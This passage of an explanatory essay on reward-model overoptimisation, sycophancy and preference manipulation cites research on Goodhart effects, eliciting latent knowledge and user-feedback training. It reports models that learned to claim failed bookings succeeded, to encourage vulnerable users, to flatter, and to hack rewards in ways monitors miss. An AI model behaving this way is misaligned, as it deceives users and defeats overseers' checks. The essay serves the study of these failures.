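Suppose the plans are worth 5 on average on the council's ten-point scale, with a spread of 0.5 for both true values and errors. The best-scoring of 100 plans has a predicted rating of 6.8 but is worth about 5.9. Residents rate the bus 6, so the council would scrap it for something slightly worse. The best-scoring of 10,000 plans is worth about 6.4, which is better than the bus, but its predicted rating is 7.7. With errors like these, searching more plans always finds better ones, but it also makes the predicted ratings more exaggerated.

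The disaster check has the same weakness. Suppose 1 in 100 dangerous plans passes it by mistake. If an agent revises a dangerous plan 50 times without removing the danger, and each revision has an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential, so huge values occasionally occur, as they do in financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy-tailed errors can make searching for the top-scoring plan useless. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

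Let $V$ be a plan's true value, $X$ the error and $V+X$ the score. An agent picks at random among plans that score at least $t$. As $t$ rises,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

so the chosen plan ends up no better on average than a random one. The theorem has these conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is.
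- Extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. For some $p>1$, the chance that $V$ exceeds $t$, multiplied by $t^p$ and divided by the chance that $X$ exceeds $t$, goes to zero.

If the errors are independent with tails thinner than any exponential, and $V$ has no upper limit, the chosen plan's expected value instead grows without limit.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a rare fault adds between 20 and 1,000 points to the score of 1 plan in 1,000, whatever the plan's quality. The top-scoring plan out of 100 is then worth 1.6 on average instead of 1.8, because there is a 10 per cent chance that its score is faulty. The top-scoring plan out of 1,000 is worth 0.8 instead of 2.3. With 10,000 plans, the top score is almost certain to be faulty, and the top-scoring plan is worth 0 on average, the same as a random plan.

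A ten-point scale rules out errors of 1,000 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score avoids the catastrophe in their theorem. But a fault that gives useless plans a score of 9.9 would do the same damage if good plans rarely scored that high.

As a safeguard, RLHF usually penalizes a model for drifting from the original model, but this does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift. It does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing something that the reward model rates far too highly.

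Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and then searching for texts with extreme scores. The results mostly suggested light tails. Reward models of this kind still give worse results under heavy optimisation. The researchers think this happens because the errors depend on the quality of the text the model is scoring.

Even normal errors can cause trouble in that case. Suppose half of all plans are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth −1. The predictor's errors average zero for both kinds, but their spread is 0.5 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. A council might well face something like this, because a badly prepared memo leaves out facts that the predictor needs.

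| Plans that score above | Share that are bad | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 75% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 99.9% | −1.0 |

Here, a moderately high score suggests that a plan is good, but a very high score suggests that it is terrible. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for normally distributed errors. As the search covers more plans, the true value of the top-scoring plan approaches the value at which errors are most widely spread, which can be lower than the value of a random plan.

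### The measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers could be optimised against real reward models before the answers got worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

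They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In the other, best-of-$n$, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score $R$, measured from a starting point of zero, followed a different formula for each:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

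Here $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ this divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 2.9 for 10,000. The coefficient $\alpha$ gives the initial benefit of optimising, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that benefit declines. Both coefficients depend on the reward model's size and training data.

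Suppose $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ is 0.25. The gold score is then 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.81 for the best of 10,000. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

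Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data generally helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ partly to the ordinary optimiser's curse, which reduces the benefit but can't make the curve turn down. They attribute most of $\beta$ to answers so unusual that the reward model's training no longer applies to them. For example, a model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

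The gold model's judgements were correct by definition, so the curves leave out any damage from human judges' own mistakes.

### Newer reward models and larger searches

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for DPO and related methods, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that for best-of-$n$ and some related methods, under fairly mild conditions, the true score has at most one turning point. It can rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

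Accuracy sometimes falls steeply when a reward model has more answers to choose from. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model choose among them. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. On hard reasoning problems, which were less like the reward model's training data, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. In one case, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, methodical answer that was wrong.

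Gui and colleagues found this problem much less often in a wider test of 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs, and three others picked worse programs the more they had to choose from. One of those three was the very large Nemotron-340B, so making a reward model larger is not enough to prevent the problem.

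These results are encouraging only for searches of that size. An agent choosing among 10,000 plans depends on roughly the top ten-thousandth of the predictor's scores, which a test with 32 answers hardly touches. Gui and colleagues showed how little a small test reveals. If two predictors differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, the results of picking the best of $N$ differ by at most

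$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\left(1-(1-\delta)^N\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible outcomes. A fault in the top ten-thousandth can change the average result of a 100-plan search by at most 1 per cent of that range. For a search of 10,000 plans, the limit is 63 per cent.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out an upper limit on the gain over a random choice in a simplified model:

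$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true values, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If $\sigma$ is half a rating point and $p$ is 0.1, the gain is at most 1.9 points with 5,000 comparisons and 2.1 points with 50,000. The team also ran experiments like Gao's, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew about as slowly as one would expect from the formula.

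Choosing the top-scoring action for a robot causes the same problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the more candidate actions there are, the more selection favours those with overoptimistic scores.

### Remedies and their costs

**Shrinking scores towards the average.** In the first example, the council could halve each plan's lead over the average, so that 6.8 becomes 5.9 and the bus stays. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of this correction. A similar paper appeared a year after theirs. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of its co-authors, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate from a whole group of options how much to shrink their scores.

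Halving every lead doesn't change which plan comes first. To change the ranking, the council has to shrink uncertain scores more than reliable ones. Suppose a familiar kind of scheme scores 6.4 with an error spread of 0.25, and an unusual one scores 7 with a spread of 1. The formula reduces them to 6.1 and 5.4, so the familiar scheme wins and narrowly beats the bus. But someone must know those spreads, and can learn them only from plans with known results. The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed and don't depend on a plan's quality. In the example with good and bad plans, a score of 3 should count against a plan, which shrinking scores towards the average can't achieve.

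One way to reduce these errors is to score each plan with several predictors and use the lowest score. If three predictors each overrate 1 plan in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, all three will overrate the same plan only once in a billion plans. But predictors built from the same language model and the same van records will share many errors. If all three overrate the same 1 plan in 10,000, a search through 10,000 plans has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such plan. The method also triples the computation needed for scoring and tends to reject plans on which the predictors disagree, including some good ones.

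Yu and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive form of caution that uses a single reward model. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each is chosen from 512 candidates.

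| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Hard reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped every time, but on the two harder tests it worked better without the reward model, whose scores had become misleading. It also lowers the score of anything unusual, including the untried plans Dearnaley had in mind.

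**Choosing at random among good plans.** Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016. An agent draws plans from a source that people consider reasonably safe, keeps the top tenth by score, and picks one of those at random. If 1 in 10,000 plans from the source would kill somebody, the chosen plan has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, because deadly plans can be at most ten times as common in the top tenth as in the source. The drawback is that the chosen plan is less valuable when the scores are sound. In the first example, it is worth about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the top-scoring of 100 plans. But it is still worth about 1.2 if 1 plan in 1,000 has a faulty score, even with 10,000 candidates.

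The protection disappears if the agent keeps raising the threshold above which it picks at random, a method Kwa and colleagues showed to be useless when errors are heavy-tailed. A fixed share can also be too strict. With the good and bad plans above, nearly half of the top tenth are bad, compared with about a fifth of the top half.

Soft best-of-$n$ is a related method that picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score. With $\lambda=2$, three plans that score 7.7, 7.2 and 6.9 have probabilities of 64, 23 and 13 per cent of being picked. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen $\lambda$ avoids the fall in true scores, but finding that $\lambda$ requires some true scores. In the robot experiments, the method gave only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both safety and success at the task.

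A developer can reduce these errors by searching less, stopping at the number of candidates that gave the best results in checked cases. For the six combinations in which top scores were misleading, Gui and colleagues found that such a limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points, and soft selection did about as well. Where errors are harmless, the developer can miss good plans by stopping early. The limit is also hard to enforce because it must cover every search that uses the predictor. If 20 consultants each use the council's predictor to submit the best of 500 drafts, the council's top-scoring plan is the best of 10,000 drafts.

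**Collecting fresh human judgements.** Developers can have people judge the plans that the search favours, retrain the predictor on those judgements, and search again. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final score, if the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=1$, $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.25$ and $d=10$, using four rounds instead of one raises the final score from 4.2 to 7.7. They had not tested those assumptions, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

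Which plans people review matters a great deal. In the example with faulty scores, about ten of the 10,000 plans are faulty, and all of them are at the top of the list. Reviewers who read the top 20 will see them all, while those who read 20 random plans have a 2 per cent chance of seeing any. An experienced transport officer can spot some faults, such as too few phone operators, in an afternoon. But hindsight ratings take a year per round, so four rounds would take at least four years.

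### Signs that the search has gone too far

The clearest sign of magnified errors is that predicted scores keep rising as the search grows, while outcomes in checked cases do not. A ministry could test for this by randomly assigning 60 towns to three groups, using a search of a different size for each group, and surveying passengers a year later. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Plans searched per town | Mean predicted rating | Mean actual rating, ordinary curse | Mean actual rating, overoptimisation |
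|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The plans do worse than forecast in both cases, so that gap alone doesn't show that searching does harm. The ministry has to check whether the actual ratings rise or fall. If ratings vary between towns with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two groups of 20 towns has a standard error of about 0.16, so a fall from 5.7 to 5.2 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The ministry would then go back to searching 100 plans. It could get an earlier hint from results that arrive within weeks, such as unanswered calls.

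A developer can use existing records to compare the average outcome of the top-scoring plans with the average for all plans. If the top plans did worse, a larger search will probably do harm. In Gui and colleagues' data, this comparison almost perfectly separated the cases that needed a limit on the search from those that didn't. Ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, but the spread of the scores alone was useless, so a developer can't find the problem without knowing how some of the plans turned out. Even then, a developer can miss the problem if a plan earns its high ratings by misleading the residents, because the predicted and actual ratings rise together.

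## Plans that win approval by misleading or changing people

Even a predictor that makes no errors can recommend a bad plan, because people are sometimes satisfied with things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, they may enjoy praise, or the plan may have changed what they want. Suppose a town whose bus scores 6 out of 10 considers these changes to the route:

- The bus takes a shorter road over a steep hill. The council halves the number of brake inspections to pay for new seats, and stops publishing the results. Passengers like the seats and rate the service 7.
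- The route stays the same, but every passenger gets a letter claiming that the council redesigned it around that passenger's own excellent suggestions. The average rating rises to 6.8.
- The bus stops going to the market town across the river. For a year, the council's chatbot tells everyone who asks about travel that people are happier when they shop and meet friends close to home. Residents rate the service 3 in the first year and 8 after that.

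The predictor forecasts all these ratings correctly. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the highest rating will tend to find such tricks, even if nobody meant to deceive the residents. More accurate forecasts would only help the agent find them.

### Hiding bad results

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them. But some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. The prediction model must contain some information about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the footage correctly, but that information is hard to extract.

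An obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the same evidence would believe, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer a question about the bus's brakes:

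| Case | Real state of the brakes | What the paperwork suggests | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | Sound | Sound | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Training example | Worn | Worn | "Unsafe" | "Unsafe" |
| The hill plan, after the cut in inspections | Worn | Sound | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |

Both reporters get every training example right, so they incur the same penalty, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between them. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose inspectors relying on paperwork give the wrong label for 3 buses in 100, and both reporters are 99 per cent sure of their answers. The simulator matches all 100 labels and incurs an average logarithmic penalty of 0.01, while the translator contradicts three of them and incurs an average of 0.15.

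*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, then every model capable enough to earn the best possible score under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. The same thing may happen if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and no method that judges a model only by its behaviour can rule it out.

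These theorems don't rule out honest models. Training might still produce a direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that translating would be the natural way for a reporter to answer. Developers could also look inside the model, which the theorems don't cover. For a town bus, the council could send a mechanic to inspect it without warning. Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with adding more checks of this kind, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that fool those too.

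A satisfaction predictor forecasts what people will say, so it should behave like a human simulator when the question is about ratings. It also might not represent the condition of the brakes. The diamond model has to represent the tampering to forecast the footage, but a model can forecast passengers' ratings without representing the brakes, unless worn brakes are likely to affect those ratings. Developers therefore have to train the predictor to forecast the condition of the brakes as well, using buses that mechanics have examined.

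Experiments have shown models learning to hide bad results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming that bookings had succeeded, carrying on as if it had never tried to book, or suggesting that the weather was too bad for the trip. A van-booking assistant trained on ratings at the end of each call would have the same incentive. Asking for the rating after the van was due would remove the incentive to lie about the booking, much as Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight did for shoppers, but not the incentive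 to hide faults that passengers never see, such as bad brakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that an imperfect training reward led models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. With a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A council that picked its planning software by how much officials liked the reports could therefore pick the less accurate program.

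### Flattery that raises real ratings

Meta has tested whether a model can predict real users' approval. People who chat with Meta AI can react to a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these reactions. They then used it to score the answers that ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot gave to the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each one.

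None of those ten versions had been trained to win Love reactions. The team then trained chatbots on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, using another reward model to score helpfulness. They tested three of these chatbots on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on predicted Love | Change in predicted Love | Change in real Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
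|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The most heavily optimised chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who were still typing. Both optimised chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The largest gains in Love reactions came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

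Users really did give more hearts to the less helpful chatbot, so this was not ordinary overoptimisation. Han and colleagues warned that their reward model mainly captures positive tone and seems poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They recommended using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy. Similarly, a council could trust a forecast that flattering letters will raise ratings, but it would still have to time the bus to find out whether it runs on schedule.

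OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

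OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

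This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't measure how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings. But it does show that a trial scored by satisfaction can't detect flattery, because flattery raises the score. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with any flattery that people come to resent.

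The harm can also fall on a few people and not show up in an average. Williams and colleagues simulated users who told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background notes suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. Among 400 passengers, 2 per cent is eight people, and an auditor who read the conversations of 20 random passengers would miss all eight about two times in three.

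The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data and using another AI to remove harmful conversations from it. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes did better. The users were simulated, and the notes contained hints of their weaknesses, so vulnerable real users would probably be harder to identify.

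### What flattery does to people

Experiments suggest that people like sycophantic AI even when it does them no good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the replies of 11 models with those of humans and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

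In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those with the endorsing chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In participants' letters to the other person, 50 per cent of the endorsed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the criticised group. The endorsed group also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

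Even a later rating may not reveal the harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, while others talked with a neutral or challenging one, or with no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot kept its higher ratings for helpfulness throughout, and its users felt more and more understood. But at the end they rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people, but a survey only about the chatbot would not have detected it.

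People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66.

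Developers also can't count on people to see through sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reviews recent work and notes that users are unlikely to notice it when it happens. Telling them about it may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, labels changed what participants thought of the AI but did not make them meaningfully more willing to repair a relationship or less sure that they were right.

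The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a sycophantic chatbot, which offered 63 per cent more arguments for their side than against it. The choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it, whereas they would have been further apart if it had simply hardened people's opinions. Participants' answers to questions with a correct solution also became more accurate. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the outcome, 82 per cent expected people to move apart.

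Participants found a more sycophantic version of the model less useful and less enjoyable, and it made their choices converge less. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared flattery with criticism but did not test a group that got no advice. Slanted advice can be worse than frank advice but still better than none because it contains useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to allow for the slant. The council's letters contain no information about the route, so passengers would gain only the pleasure of reading them.

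### Which preferences should count

The market-town plan raises a question that better information can't answer, because the residents already know the bus no longer crosses the river and, after a year, sincerely don't mind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the example of Alice, who is in poor health and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

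They describe a person's state of mind at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, by $\theta_t$. The reward $R_{\theta_t}$ is how a person in that state would judge what happens when the AI takes action $a_t$ and the world moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. An AI could add up the judgements people make at the time, or judge everything by their original state of mind, $\theta_0$:

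$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

It could also judge everything by their final state of mind. Over five years, the town's totals would be:

| Whose judgement counts | Keep the route | Cut it and run the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Residents as they are each year | 30 | 35 |
| Residents as they were at the start | 30 | 15 |
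| Residents as they are at the end | 30 | 40 |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time rule, according to Carroll and colleagues, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially values this at −100, but once converted he values each further exposure at +100. Over more than two steps, the system gets the highest total score by converting him.

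A shorter time limit weakens this incentive. Over two years, keeping the town's route scores 12 and the campaign scores 11, but over three years the campaign leads 19 to 18. Carroll and colleagues warn that shorter limits can create other incentives to influence people. A short limit would also rule out late hindsight ratings.

Using people's original preferences protects the market route, but it can lock in mistakes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, then under this rule the system should keep feeding him conspiracy theories forever. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's original preferences may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. A town that followed this rule could never adopt vans that residents dislike at first but would later prefer for good reasons.

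A developer can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate. Suppose the council replaced the market route with free cycling lessons, and residents again rated the plan 3 in the first year and 8 afterwards. The table would be identical, but many people would welcome this plan and object to the chatbot campaign. The developer also has to consider how the change came about, including whether residents knew about it and could refuse.

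Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count and found serious flaws in all of them. Some rewarded influence that people would object to, while others were so strict that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. For example, if the council required a plan to win by both the original and the final preferences, that would stop the chatbot campaign but also the cycling lessons. The researchers were still cautiously hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes should count.

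### How far an AI can change people's minds

The danger also depends on how much influence an AI has in practice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who used a specially built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

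The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more precise three-question scale did detect a slight shift. The open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. The arguments also had little effect on those who saw them, moving their opinions by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded.

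Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Training an AI to please its users would therefore discourage it somewhat from arguing with them, but not from agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues found that an AI's agreement can change how people see a conflict while making them like the AI more.

These results are reassuring about a general-purpose chatbot that slips politics into other conversations, but less so about the council's chatbot, because people who ask it about travel have already raised the subject. Its effect might be closer to that of the open conversation, although Velez and colleagues measured that effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that spoke well of it, and about 60 per cent of the initial effect remained three weeks later.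 Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a model trained specifically to persuade might be more persuasive.

A plan can also change what people want without any argument, as with the resident who stopped missing the evening choir. To separate this from the chatbot's influence, the council could cut the route everywhere but run the campaign only in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. If residents rate the cut 8 with the campaign and 4 without it, the chatbot accounts for four points. The rise from 3 to 4 without the campaign may mean that residents have found good alternatives or have given up on the trip, and the council would have to ask them which.

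## Getting the model to act on its judgement and correct it

An agent could read the predictor's correct forecast that the vans will leave a dialysis patient stranded and still launch them. Dearnaley suspected that developers could fairly easily train an agent to act on what it knows, but later experiments support this only in part. The agent also needs a way to correct its idea of what people want. Dearnaley thinks a capable agent will do this by itself if its initial idea is nearly right.

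### Connecting the forecast to the agent

Developers can make the agent consult the predictor before it acts, put a separate filter between the agent and the world, or use the predictor's scores as a training reward.

A compulsory check is closest to Dearnaley's proposal. Ordinary software sends each plan to the predictor and shows the agent the forecast before it can continue. The agent still decides how to respond to the forecast. If it reads that the van plan has a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm, it might reason that most patients have neighbours with cars, and carry on.

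A filter takes that decision away from the agent. For example, a separate program could hold the password to the booking system and release it only for plans that score well enough. This works even if the agent doesn't care what residents want, but the filter can check only the plans that reach it. If it blocks any change that would lower satisfaction by more than 0.2 points, an agent could still make ten timetable changes that each lower it by 0.1 points, for a total loss of a full point.

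The predictor can replace the reward model in RLHF, so that training changes the agent's habits. The new habits may carry over to decisions that no check covers, such as how to word a letter to residents. But the agent may also learn to exploit the predictor's errors, and punishing it for this can backfire. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also encourages it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing those instead, which is harder but more robust.

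Developers can combine these methods, but a combination is much weaker if every part relies on the same predictor. Suppose 50 of an agent's plans would strand a patient, and the compulsory check stops 40 of them. A filter that uses a different predictor catches nine of the other ten, but one that uses the same predictor as the check may miss all ten. A predictor that was used as a training reward is an especially poor choice for the filter, because training has favoured the plans it overrates.

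### The dispute over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic about alignment. They had often warned about machines that follow instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what its users mean.

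Barnett distinguished an AI that merely understands human values from a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. An AI could understand values but lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers ethical questions openly, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as good as an average person's. Barnett expected that people could soon use a later version as an adequate "human value function". This would solve the problem of specifying human values, but not the separate problem of making an AI care about them.

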